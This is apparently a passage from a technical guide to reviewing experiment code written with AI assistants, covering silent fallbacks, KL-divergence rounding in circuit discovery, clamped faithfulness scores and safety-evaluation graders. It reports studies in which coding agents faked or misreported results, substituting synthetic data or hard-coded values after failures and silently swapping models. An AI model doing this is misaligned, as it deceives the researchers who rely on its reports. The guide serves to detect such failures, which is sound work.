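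Code can skip bad entries without an exception handler. In pandas, `to_numeric` with `errors="coerce"` turns unreadable entries into NaN, and `mean` then ignores them. A check such as `assert len(scores) == len(prompts)` catches entries skipped in a loop, but it misses the pandas case because the column keeps its full length, so the reviewer has to count the valid entries.

Data can also stay missing after the fault is fixed if the incomplete results were stored. In one of the Earth-science systems, a tool received a request for a period that ended in the future. It returned the data that existed, reported success for the whole period, and stored the shortened series under the full range of dates, so later requests would get the same shortened series. After repairing a handler, the experimenter should therefore delete any stored intermediate results before rerunning the experiment.

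### Switching to a simpler method

Goedecke's wiki program groups pages with the Louvain method and falls back to alphabetical order, a typical case of a substituted method. Goedecke also mentions spam detectors that revert to a basic keyword check and programs that return a fixed reply when a request to an AI model fails.

A complete switch might produce a score low enough to attract attention, but a partial switch is harder to notice. Suppose an experimenter tests the program on 100 wikis. The Louvain method works on 70 of them and scores 0.90, while the alphabetical fallback handles the other 30 and scores 0.50. The program reports the average, 0.78. If a rival method scores 0.80, the experimenter will reject Louvain, the better method, because of a bug.

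A reviewer can detect the switch with an input for which the two methods must give different results. For the wiki program, this can be six pages named a to f, with a, c and e linked to one another and b, d and f linked to one another. The Louvain method returns those two groups, while splitting the pages alphabetically into two equal groups gives a, b, c and d, e, f. This test shows only that the main method can run, so the program should also return the name of the method used with every result.

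The code that actually ran has to set that name. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a weekly review program fell back to a mechanical text filter when its call to a language model failed. The filter presented leftover headings as the review, and the program still wrote `"llm": true` in its status file. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

A substitution can also happen between two steps of a project. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a regional climate study for which someone had selected ten models, including three high-resolution ones that could represent the region's mountains. In a later session, the agent downloaded the data but replaced those three with standard-resolution versions. It mentioned some smaller substitutions in footnotes but presented the result as coming from the ten selected models. In an AI experiment, an agent might replace a large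 language model with a smaller one from the same family because the large one doesn't fit in memory. The program should save the exact name and version of each model it loads, and the reviewer should compare them with the plan.

### Substituting synthetic data

In the most harmful form, the program invents its input or its results.

```python
try:
    x, y = load_data(path)
except FileNotFoundError:
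    x = torch.randn(1000, 512)
    y = torch.randint(0, 2, (1000,))
```

With random inputs and labels, a classifier gets about half of new examples right. An experimenter comparing two classifiers would find no difference between them and might publish a negative result. If the assistant tries to make the data realistic, such as by deriving the labels from the inputs, the classifiers may score very well.

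*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provided the best-known early evidence that research agents make up results when experiments fail. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthesized or placeholder data. Judging by the execution logs, the agent typically hit a runtime error or a missing software package, then generated results instead of reporting the failure. It did so even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

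AI judges with access to the code identified the eight cases. Human reviewers, who mainly read the papers, caught some of them because the numbers made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing where 0.5 was expected. With only ten tasks, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 44% to 97%, and the model is now old, so the result is useful mainly as history.

Qiu and colleagues found the same sequence with newer agents in March 2026. They tested six combinations of model and agent software, three times each, on 30 papers. The best, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34%. It scored 92% for following the instructions but only 21% for data accuracy. No agent fully reproduced any paper. In several tasks, an agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow convergence, and then filled the output files with fixed values, fitted curves or simplified formulas.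 The instructions prohibited fixed values, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of such instructions during long tasks.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to simulate a quantum system with a standard but demanding method. It wrote most of the simulation, but the scripts that produced the figures never used it. They plotted exponential curves with decay rates that the agent had typed into the code. Searching for `except` will not find this kind of substitution, because the agent saw the error itself and rewrote the program, leaving no exception handler to find. The reviewer has to trace each saved result back, line by line, to the data or simulation that should have produced it.

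### A checker that stops on random data

The Earth-science systems had the same problem. When downloads failed, agents put random numbers in variables named as if they held climate-model output. In another case, tools made up climate averages and cited real datasets as the source. In response, Kuznetsov and colleagues added a rule to the program that checks the agents' code before it runs. The rule rejects code that uses random numbers in place of model output, and the developers report that it has already stopped real code. They also banned synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that can't reach its data must return an explicit failure that names what is missing.

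The first rule needs adjusting for machine learning, where programs use random numbers to initialise weights, shuffle examples and sample text. Stopping on every random number would block nearly every correct program. A better rule would stop on random numbers inside an exception handler, and on any that the program later treats as data, labels or scores. Neither version would catch the typed-in decay rates. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend that checkers also flag fixed arrays of "results", which would catch some of these cases but not a formula that generates the values.

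Few experiments need synthetic fallbacks, so a ban on them is easier to adopt. Synthetic data is fine for testing whether the code runs, as long as someone has to request it explicitly and the program marks the output as synthetic.

### Fallbacks in code and numbers invented in the write-up

An agent can also run a genuine experiment and then misreport it. Misreporting needs different checks from faking an experiment, although studies often call both "fabrication".

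| How the wrong number arises | Is it in the result files? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A handler substitutes a value or data during the run | Yes | Count how often the handler fires |
| The agent rewrites the program to generate results | Yes | Trace the saved result back to its source |
| The write-up uses a number from another run or metric | Yes, in the wrong place | Check which run produced the number |
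| The write-up contains a number that no run produced | No | Search the result files |

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly measured write-up errors. Three agents each wrote 39 computer-science papers and ran the experiments for them, and the researchers compared the papers with the agents' files. The reported results failed to match the files in about 2 of the papers by Codex with GPT-5.4 (5%), 12 by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 (31%) and 30 by Kimi Code with K2.5 (77%). An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers about the same average score as human submissions to a leading conference. Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could also see the code and logs.

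Zhang and colleagues counted papers that disagreed with their own results files. Their 5% for Codex is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often fallbacks occur, because a paper that correctly copies a score invented by a handler still matches its file. Their 31% for Claude Code also can't be compared with the eight out of ten in MLR-Bench to show progress, because MLR-Bench counted results that came from synthetic data.

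Most wrong numbers in agent-written papers may be misattributed rather than invented. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that agents had written for a benchmark of open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. An automatic test of whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers, so it would miss most of the errors.

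Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also checks whether the text around a number matches the context of the result. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. However, it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were correct too. A reviewer could use it to decide which numbers to check by hand. Like the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the program accepts a number that a fallback wrote to the right file.

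The same study offers some evidence about substitutions in code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed the benchmark's official verdicts and found that the criterion for hard-coded values almost never caught anything. Agents may now hard-code values less often than they did in the older studies. However, the verdicts came from a single AI judge, and a second judge using a different model passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30, so the first judge may have missed some cases. None of these studies measures how often a fallback in an experiment's code changes a result.

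### What 4,286 tests missed

Automated tests are a weak defence against these failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* covers eight weeks of a personal-assistant system that one person ran with help from Claude. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, yet it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked healthy. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. In about 70% of cases, a person discovered the failure by noticing something odd while reading the system's output, such as a summary that seemed shallow.

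The study included only failures that the tests had missed, so it can't show what share of all failures tests catch. It also covers a single system, and the people who ran that system classified the incidents. But one incident shows how so many tests can miss a fallback. A function looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it in a fourth, so the function fell back to a mode without filtering for five days. The tests had passed because their author had arranged the test files according to the same wrong assumption. An assistant that writes both an experiment and its tests can easily build the same wrong assumption into both.

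The function had logged the fallback, but nobody read the entry. Reviewers can guard against this by reading a random sample of individual inputs, outputs and scores from each condition before looking at any averages. This takes about half an hour and may well also turn up repeated scores, placeholder text or answers to the wrong question.

### When catching an error is right

Long experiments need some exception handlers. If an experiment sends 10,000 requests to a model over a network, a few will probably time out, and losing the whole run would be wasteful. Retrying those requests is reasonable if the program counts the retries and stops when they don't help.

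```python
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        reply = ask_model(prompt)
        break
    except TimeoutError:
        retries[condition] += 1
else:
    raise RuntimeError(f"no reply to prompt {prompt.id}")
```

Python runs the `else` block only if the loop ends without reaching `break`, which here means all three attempts failed. The handler catches only one kind of error from one line, so it can't hide a bug elsewhere.

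Retrying after a timeout repeats a measurement that never finished, but code that keeps asking until it gets a readable answer throws away completed measurements. This inflates the accuracy in the same way as skipping garbled answers. The code should still count timeouts for each condition, since long answers are more likely to time out than short ones.

An experimenter may also expect some failures and decide in advance how to treat them. For example, a benchmark's published rules might count an unreadable answer as wrong, or an experimenter comparing learning rates might expect some training runs to diverge. The handler is then part of the method, as long as the program reports the number of failures. When the experimenter has no rule for a failure, the program should record the result as missing. Kuznetsov and colleagues make this a design rule by requiring that "unknown" be an allowed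 answer.

If a handler raises a new error, it should keep the original one, which Python does with `raise ... from e`. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a daily summary that failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A provider had reported the real cause, a used-up free quota, but three programs in a row had each passed on less of the message.

### Questions for each handler

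This short script lists every handler in a Python file that never raises an error again.

```python
import ast, sys

for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(path).read())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
            if not any(isinstance(n, ast.Raise) for n in ast.walk(node)):
                print(path, node.lineno)
```

A text search can find many of the substitutions that don't use a handler.

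| Form | Search for |
|---|---|
| Ignored errors | `suppress`, `return_exceptions=True` |
| Missing settings | `.get(`, `getattr(`, `setdefault`, `defaultdict`, `or` followed by a constant |
| Skipped items | `continue`, `dropna`, `nanmean`, `errors="coerce"`, `on_bad_lines` |
| Simpler methods | `fallback`, `backup`, `simple`, `ImportError` |
| Synthetic data | `random`, `randn`, `dummy`, `mock`, `placeholder`, `synthetic` |

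For each line that turns up, the reviewer should ask:

- Which errors can this line catch, and could a typing mistake or a wrong matrix shape be among them? If so, name the expected error and put fewer lines inside the `try`.
- What does the program continue with? Look for old values left in variables as well as explicit defaults.
- Could a successful run have produced the same value? If it could, replace it with `None` or let the program stop.
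- Where does the value go next? A substitute that enters an average, a denominator or a stored file does more harm than one that affects only a progress message.
- Does the research plan or the published method call for this behavior?
- How many times did it happen in each condition, and do the saved results include that number?
- Has anyone seen it happen? Tests rarely run the error handling in agents' code, so it is worth causing the error once on purpose, for example by renaming the data file, and checking what ends up in the results.

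## Reviewing an interpretability experiment

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its outputs, often by changing one small part of the network and measuring how much the output changes. Most parts have very little effect on any one task, so most of these measurements are tiny. Code that rounds or clamps tiny values may do little harm in ordinary training, but it can affect a large share of the results in these experiments.

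### Scoring the connections in a model

In circuit discovery, researchers treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges carry information between them. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that accounts for the model's behavior on one task. One much-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes this task.

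To find the circuit, the program first runs the model normally and records the probability p of every possible next token. It then removes one edge, often by replacing the signal on that edge with the signal from a different sentence, and records the new probabilities q. The edge's score is the KL divergence between the two,

KL = Σ p · log(p/q),

where the sum runs over all tokens. The program keeps the edges whose scores exceed a threshold.

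In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that measures of how well a circuit reproduces the full model are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how edges are removed. A fallback such as `other_signals.get(edge, 0.0)` is therefore a serious problem. If the signal from the other sentence is missing, the program changes the experiment by setting the edge to zero instead of using that signal.

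### Why nearby distributions lose accuracy

Removing an unimportant edge leaves q almost equal to p, and the usual KL formulas are least accurate for nearly equal distributions. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. Their simplest example compares two exponential distributions with rates of 1 and 1.0001. If r is the ratio of the rates, the KL is r − 1 − log r, or about 5e-9. A 32-bit program rounds r − log r from 1.000000005 to 1, then subtracts 1 and returns 0, which is the correct KL only for identical distributions.

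If r = 1 + x, the true KL is about x²/2, but the program computes it from numbers close to 1, which carry an error of about one rounding unit, u. The relative error is therefore about 2u/x². In 32-bit arithmetic, this error exceeds 100% when the rates differ by less than about 0.035%.

Next-token probabilities have the same problem. In a constructed example with two tokens, the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and removing an edge changes these to 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms of the KL divergence are −0.00009999 and +0.00010001, which add up to 2e-8. But a 32-bit program can store log(0.5) with an error of up to 3e-8, which is larger than the KL divergence itself.

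Yang and colleagues tested PyTorch's two KL functions on 8.5 million inputs covering 18 families of distributions. They calculated reference values with interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds on the exact answer. For single-variable distributions with ordinary parameters, 0.1% of the 32-bit results were off by 1% or more when the true KL was between 0.1 and 1. That share rose to 86% when the true KL was near 1e-7, and about three in ten results were negative when it was 1e-10 or smaller. In 16-bit arithmetic, similar errors begin when the true KL is near 1e-3.

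### What a clamp at zero hides

PyTorch users have reported negative KL values since 2019. Yang and colleagues found five such reports and say the standard advice is that the values are rounding error and can be clamped at zero. Miller and colleagues' circuit-discovery library, auto-circuit, has such a clamp in its metric code, with a comment about tiny negative values. An assistant trained on code and forum threads like these may well add the clamp without being asked.

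The clamp removes the negative values, which are the most visible sign of the error, but leaves every wrong positive value unchanged. It can also destroy information that the negative values contain. In one test, Yang and colleagues quantized the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, one at a time (storing each layer's weights with fewer bits). They then ranked the layers by how much this changed the output. The usual 16-bit function gave a negative average KL for 24 layers, yet it put only 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. Clamping these averages at zero would have tied all 24 layers and lost the order of 276 pairs.

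In training, the clamp also sets the gradient to zero whenever the computed KL is negative. Yang and colleagues fitted simple distributions to known targets in 16-bit arithmetic. In the worst run of one such test, the reported loss jumped between about +3 and −1.5 while the true loss stayed at 0.73. With a clamp, the negative losses would have been recorded as zero, which would indicate a perfect fit, and those steps would have produced no gradient.

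### Precision and a better formula

Switching to a more precise format can fail to fix the problem, partly because the formula still loses accuracy when the inputs are close enough. Two 32-bit rates can differ by as little as 6e-8, and for such a pair even the 64-bit formula can be off by about 6%. Yang and colleagues evaluated the usual formulas in the next more precise format, and in 22 of 23 configurations between 7% and 51% of the results for 32-bit inputs still had significant errors. These percentages overstate the practical problem, because "significant" includes errors of about one part in a million and the test deliberately included many KL values as small as 1e-15.

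The second reason, rounding in the inputs, matters more for circuits. PyTorch's `kl_div` takes log-probabilities that the program has already rounded, and converting them to 64-bit can't restore the lost digits. In tests of this function, this rounding alone changed the answer by at least 1% in 40% to 99% of the batches. The program should therefore convert the logits to 64-bit before it computes any probabilities.

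```python
def kl_from_logits(normal, ablated):
    log_p = torch.log_softmax(normal.double(), dim=-1)
    log_q = torch.log_softmax(ablated.double(), dim=-1)
    return (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_q)).sum(-1)
```

For ordinary logits, the rounding errors of this function are around 1e-15, far below the scores in a typical circuit experiment.

The repair that Yang and colleagues propose changes the formula as well. Since p and q each add up to 1, adding q − p to every term leaves the total unchanged:

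KL = Σ [p · log(p/q) − p + q].

Every term is now zero or positive, so large terms no longer cancel. In the two-token example, both terms are about 1e-8. The program must also compute each small term accurately. The repaired code does this by starting from differences between logits and using a series when p and q are close. The new formulas removed more than 97% of the significant errors in every configuration without using a more precise format. A stricter version that calculates in 64-bit and rounds once removed all of them. On a GPU, the new formulas took 2.4 to 5.9 times as long as PyTorch's for five of the seven families timed, and even longer for the other two.

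Library defaults can change a KL score too. The default setting of PyTorch's KL loss, `reduction="mean"`, does not return the true KL, according to PyTorch's documentation. It divides by the vocabulary size as well as the number of examples. With Qwen's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a true KL of 0.01 becomes 6.6e-8, which is about the smallest positive number in float16. Yang and colleagues got exactly 0 for all 28 layers this way.

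The example code in TensorFlow's *tf.keras.losses.KLD* raises every probability below 1e-7 to 1e-7. Suppose removing an edge lowers a token's probability from 1e-3 to 1e-12. The token should contribute 0.021 to the KL divergence, but with this floor it contributes 0.009.

### Wrong scores in GPT-2 circuits

Yang and colleagues scored edges with auto-circuit in four settings. Three of them used GPT-2, an older language model that interpretability researchers often study. The tasks were IOI, Greater-than, in which the model picks a number larger than an earlier one, and Docstring, in which it completes the documentation of a Python function. They compared each score with the KL computed from the same logits in 64-bit precision, and counted the score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

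| Task and model | Median score | Wrong, 32-bit | Negative, 32-bit | Wrong, 16-bit | Top 1,000 recovered, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 9e-7 | 19% | 1,449 | 81% | 96% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 9e-8 | 46% | 3,271 | 7% | 70% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 3e-8 | 59% | 4,401 | 81% | 38% |
| Docstring, 4-layer model | 2e-4 | 2% | 0 | 54% | 96% |

Despite the error rates, the 32-bit results had the same 1,000 highest-scoring edges as the reference in all four settings, because nearly all the errors were in scores below about 1e-6. With a threshold of 1e-6, rounding changed the decision for 84, 25 and 23 edges in the three GPT-2 settings, but with a threshold of 1e-4 or higher it changed none. This error therefore probably doesn't affect a paper about the strongest connections in GPT-2.

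Wrong 32-bit scores could affect the conclusions of a paper about weak connections. About three-quarters of the wrong scores in each GPT-2 setting were positive, so counting how often a clamp at zero fired would greatly understate the problem. The clamp could also produce a false finding. On IOI, it would set 4.5% of the scores to zero for GPT-2 small and 14.7% for GPT-2 medium, and an experimenter might conclude that the larger model has three times the share of connections with no effect. In the reference, only 14 connections in the small model had a score of exactly zero, and none of the 29,999 sampled connections in the medium model did.

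Low precision does much more damage to the ranking. For GPT-2 medium in 16-bit, the library's top 1,000 edges included only 38% of the true top 1,000, while the repaired KL's included 99.9%. The share of wrong scores is a poor guide to this damage. On IOI with GPT-2 small in bfloat16, only 2.5% of the scores were wrong, but the top 1,000 lost 15% of its edges.

Fixing the KL calculation isn't enough to make a 16-bit experiment reliable, because the model's own calculations are also noisy. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the median score was about 240 times as high in 16-bit as in 32-bit, and most of that was rounding noise from running the model. For GPT-2 medium, even the 16-bit reference scores had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the 32-bit ones. Researchers do use low precision to save time. *PAHQ* (2025), for example, speeds up circuit discovery with mixed precision, and also measures how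 faithfully the resulting circuit reproduces the model. That check is sensible, because in earlier work the paper cites, circuits that shared 90% of their nodes with a human-made one had a faithfulness as low as 0%.

There are other reasons for caution. Yang and colleagues used one batch and one run per setting, and they scored only 13% of GPT-2 medium's edges. They also restored each edge after scoring it, whereas the standard algorithm, ACDC, removes unimportant edges as it goes. When they ran ACDC itself on GPT-2 small, the repaired KL brought at most 3.3% more edges into agreement with the 32-bit circuit. Each decision in ACDC affects all the later ones, so even two accurate KL calculations produced noticeably different circuits.

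### A student that drifts away from its teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Yang and colleagues started with a student that was an exact copy of its teacher, so the correct loss and gradient were zero and training should not have changed the student. It changed in all 2,160 runs with PyTorch's losses and in none of the 720 runs with the repaired loss. The worst setting used 16-bit logits, a large vocabulary and Adam with a high learning rate. After 300 steps in that setting, the student's top choice differed from the teacher's on 97.4% of inputs. In 32-bit, the figure reached 47%.

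The error's effect depended mostly on the optimizer. The false gradient was so small that plain gradient descent barely moved the student, but Adam rescaled it into much larger steps.

Replacing the KL function alone did not help, because the error arises in the gradient of `log_softmax`, where PyTorch subtracts two nearly equal lists of rounded probabilities. The loss was negative at the first step in a quarter of the runs, and an assistant that responded by clamping it would be changing the wrong line of code.

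The effect seems to occur only when the student starts out nearly identical to the teacher. When Yang and colleagues started from a quantized copy of the teacher, PyTorch's loss and the repaired loss gave indistinguishable results, because the true gradient was far larger than the false one. They also found no measurable effect in several reinforcement-learning tests. Their results are a reason to recheck studies that rank or interpret tiny KL values, but little reason to doubt ordinary training runs.

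### Negative estimates that are correct

A program can sum the KL over every possible next token, but not over every possible text, because there are infinitely many. It has to estimate the KL over whole texts, for example to measure how much a prompt changes what a model writes. The simplest method is to sample texts from the first model and average log(p/q), where p and q are now the probabilities the first and second models give to a whole text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is correct on average but can be negative by chance.

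In a constructed example, four sampled texts have log-ratios of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which average 0.025. If the code clamps each one at zero before averaging, negative noise no longer cancels positive noise, and the average is biased upward to 0.1, four times as high.

An experimenter who needs non-negative values can use a different estimator. A popular one, from the AI researcher John Schulman, adds q/p − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero over samples from the first model, so it introduces no bias, and every total is zero or positive. For the four texts above, the estimate is 0.018. But its variance can be very high when q is much larger than p for some texts. Amini and colleagues compute the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each token of the sampled texts and add these up. They prove that the variance is never higher than with the simple method, and the estimate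 can't be negative.

A non-negative estimate can still be wrong. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the Schulman estimator is unbiased only if the tokens came from the first model. If a fallback supplied stored text from another source, the result would still be non-negative, but it would no longer estimate the KL.

Individual terms of the exact sum can also be negative. Charles asked on the PyTorch forum whether this was a mistake, in the thread *Negative values in unreduced kl_div result*, and the reply confirmed that it is normal. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.6 and 0.4, the terms are −0.091 and 0.112, which add up to 0.020. Clamping the negative term to zero before adding would give 0.112, more than five times the correct value.

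A large negative total usually has another cause. In another forum thread, *Torch.nn.functional.kl_div doesn't work as expected*, Daehwa reported frequent negative values from a classifier that ended in a sigmoid. A sigmoid scores each class separately, so its outputs need not add up to 1. Daehwa wrote that they did, but the sum is the first thing to check. If one model gave two classes 0.2 each and another gave them 0.5 each, the formula would return −0.37 at any precision.

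| Negative value | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One term of an exact sum | Normal | Add all the terms before doing anything else |
| An average over sampled texts | Chance | Keep the sign and report the uncertainty |
| An exact total close to zero | Rounding | Recompute it from the logits in 64-bit |
| An exact total far below zero | Usually probabilities that don't add up to 1 | Find the bug |

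### How rounding misled studies of grokking

Standard code with no added safeguard can mislead researchers too. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. Researchers usually study this with small arithmetic tasks, such as addition modulo 113. With small training sets, grokking had seemed to require regularization such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Several theories gave weight decay a central role.

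*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this apparent requirement to rounding. As a network grows more confident, the gap between the right answer's logit and the others widens. Softmax code subtracts the largest logit, so the right answer adds exactly 1 to the denominator and the wrong answers together add e^−m, where m measures the gap. In 32-bit arithmetic, once m reaches about 16.6, e^−m is smaller than the rounding unit and 1 + e^−m rounds to 1. The loss and the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit then both become exactly zero.

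Prieto and colleagues found that networks stopped generalizing when this rounding began, and that the rounding began later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. When they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks learned the general rule without any regularization. An experimenter who saw only the original runs could have concluded that these networks can't generalize without weight decay.

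The same rounding explains the "slingshot", a series of sudden loss spikes that researchers had studied as a feature of how networks learn. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that the spikes disappear if the program computes just the logits and the loss in 64-bit precision. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) describe the cycle that produces the spikes in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. While the gradients are nearly zero, Adam's running average of their squares shrinks. When a few examples fall back below the rounding limit, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a very small number, which makes the step so large that the loss jumps.

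Their fix computes the right answer's gradient as −e^−m/(1 + e^−m) instead of 1/(1 + e^−m) − 1. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but the first never subtracts 1 from a number that has rounded to 1. In one task without weight decay, a spike cut accuracy on new examples from 61% to 23% with the standard loss, while accuracy with the corrected loss kept rising to 85%.

Adam's ε also affects these experiments. Barron and colleagues show that, with weight decay, the gap stops growing at about log(1/ε). At the usual ε of 1e-8, this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6, so the network runs into the rounding problem. At 1e-7, it is 16.1, just below the limit. An assistant that raised ε tenfold "for stability" could therefore make the spikes disappear, and the experimenter might attribute their disappearance to some other change. The networks in these experiments are small and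 trained far beyond memorization, and Barron and colleagues note that such extreme gaps are uncommon in large-scale training.

An earlier version of their paper also included a mistake that a coding assistant probably made. The printed code produced NaN gradients when all but one of the logits were effectively minus infinity, as happens when a model masks out later words. Barron and colleagues blame "an over-eager agent" that had simplified the code for publication. The simplified formula seems to have been mathematically equivalent to the original, but it took the logarithm of a sum that could be zero. Muhammad Maaz found the bug, and his *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) showed that automated tests with random inputs can also find the two rounding problems that Barron and colleagues had fixed. The code that produced the results did not have the bug, which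 is a reason for reviewers to check that the published code is the code that ran.

### Similarity, steering and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have not measured how often silent safeguards distort other kinds of interpretability experiment, so the numbers in the next few examples are constructed.

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of length. An assistant may write it as `a @ b / (a.norm() * b.norm() + 1e-8)`. Because the constant is added to the product of the two lengths, it can affect the result even when each length is much larger than the constant. For two identical vectors of length 0.0001, the product is 1e-8 and the function returns 0.5 instead of 1. If a researcher compares how two fine-tuned models differ from their base model, the model that changed less will have shorter difference vectors, and the constant can make them look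 less aligned with the other model's than they are. A vector of length zero gets a similarity of 0, which looks like "unrelated" even though a zero vector has no direction to compare. A reviewer can check for these problems by plotting each similarity against the smaller of the two lengths.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. Suppose the code clamps activations at ±10, and the activations are close to zero before steering. A concept vector adds 12 to a single coordinate, while a random control vector of the same length adds 1 to each of 144 coordinates. The clamp shortens the concept vector to 10 and leaves the control unchanged, so the two no longer have equal strength. Doubling the concept vector also has no further effect, which can look as if the model has stopped responding to steering. The program should save the change that reached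 the next layer, for every strength and for the controls.

An assistant may instead rescale the activations to their original length after steering. If the original vector and the steering vector both have length 10 and are at right angles, their sum has length 14.1. Scaling it back to 10 shrinks the original part to 7.1. This rescaling weakens everything else the model was representing at that point, which alone could change its answers.

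Sparse autoencoders contain a clamp by design. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses the standard form, in which the ReLU function replaces negative feature activations with zero. Researchers also use "clamping" to mean a deliberate intervention in which they fix a feature at a chosen value to see what happens.

An added upper limit on activations can hide which texts activate a feature most strongly, and researchers often read those texts to work out what the feature represents. If the three strongest activations are 22, 35 and 60 and the code caps them at 20, all three tie with every other text above the cap, and the "top" examples are whichever the program lists first. The score for how well an autoencoder reconstructs its input needs a similar check. The usual score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared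 error to the variance of the input, so it is negative when the reconstruction is worse than using the average input. Forcing the score into the range from 0 to 1 would change a −3 to 0, making a broken autoencoder look as if it did no worse than the average.

### Faithfulness scores forced into the range from 0 to 1

Once researchers have a circuit, they want to know how well it reproduces the full model. Some use KL again, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Another common measure compares three versions of the model: the full model, the circuit alone, and the model with every component removed. Let m be a measure of performance, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Faithfulness is then

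f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

When f is 0, the circuit recovers none of the full model's performance, and when f is 1, it matches the full model. f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the full model's performance, and it can be negative if the circuit does worse than the empty model. An assistant may read f as a percentage and add `f.clamp(0, 1)`, which changes these values to 1 and 0.

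Faithfulness scores can exceed 1. Hanna and Mueller studied how Pythia-70m, a small language model, processes sentences that first suggest the wrong reading. Their circuits for two types of sentence had faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48. They take scores far above or below 1 as a sign that the circuit is missing important features. Clamping the scores to a maximum of 1 would have hidden this sign by changing 3.48 to a perfect score.

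The clamp also distorts averages. In a constructed example, a circuit scores 1.4 on one prompt and 0.6 on another. The average is 1.0, but after clamping it is 0.8. Neither average describes the circuit well, because the circuit misses the full model by 0.4 on both prompts. Mueller and colleagues keep such errors from cancelling by also measuring the distance |1 − f|, where f is the circuit's score, and averaging it over circuits of different sizes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this measure too. If the code clamps f first, the distances in the example become 0 and 0.4, and their average falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Clamping therefore makes the same circuit look worse on average score and better on average distance. Mueller and colleagues leave both measures unbounded because setting limits would lose information.

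The denominator needs checking as well. Suppose the full model beats the empty one by 2 on the first prompt and by only 0.01 on the second, while the circuit beats it by 1.8 and 0.05. The two scores are 0.9 and 5, which average 2.95. Clamping the second score to 1 lowers the average to 0.95, which looks reasonable but hides that the second prompt provides almost no information about the circuit. Dividing the circuit's total by the full model's total gives 1.85/2.01, or 0.92, without any clamp. The experimenter should choose between the two kinds of average before seeing the scores, since they measure slightly different things. It also helps to study only tasks that the full model performs well, as Mueller and colleagues advise. In their tests, GPT-2 small got none of the addition problems right, so a circuit's faithfulness score on that task would mean very little.

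## Reviewing a safety evaluation

Many safety evaluations try to show that something bad does not happen, for example that a model refuses dangerous requests or that an agent can't break into a computer. If the measuring program breaks, it usually finds nothing bad either, which lowers the measured rate of harmful behavior. Developers hoped for a low rate, so they have less reason to look for a fault than in a capability test, where a broken grader tends to lower a score they hoped would be high.

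Many of these evaluations use a second language model as a grader. The program sends the grader each answer and searches the grader's reply for a verdict. An assistant might write the search like this.

```python
def is_harmful(reply):
    match = re.search(r"VERDICT: (HARMFUL|SAFE)", reply)
    return match is not None and match.group(1) == "HARMFUL"
```

The check for `None` prevents a crash when the reply contains no verdict, but it also counts every such reply as "safe". A reviewer can't find the problem by searching for exception handlers or default values, and the line looks like ordinary careful programming.

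### Answers without a readable verdict

Suppose two models each give 120 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, and the grader is always right when the program can read its verdict. The program can't read the verdicts on 80 of model A's answers, 40 of them harmful, and 10 of model B's, 5 of them harmful. Harmful answers could easily be overrepresented among the unreadable cases, since a grader may refuse to discuss them. The table shows the harm rate under different ways of treating these cases.

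| Unreadable cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Left out | 8.7% | 11.6% |
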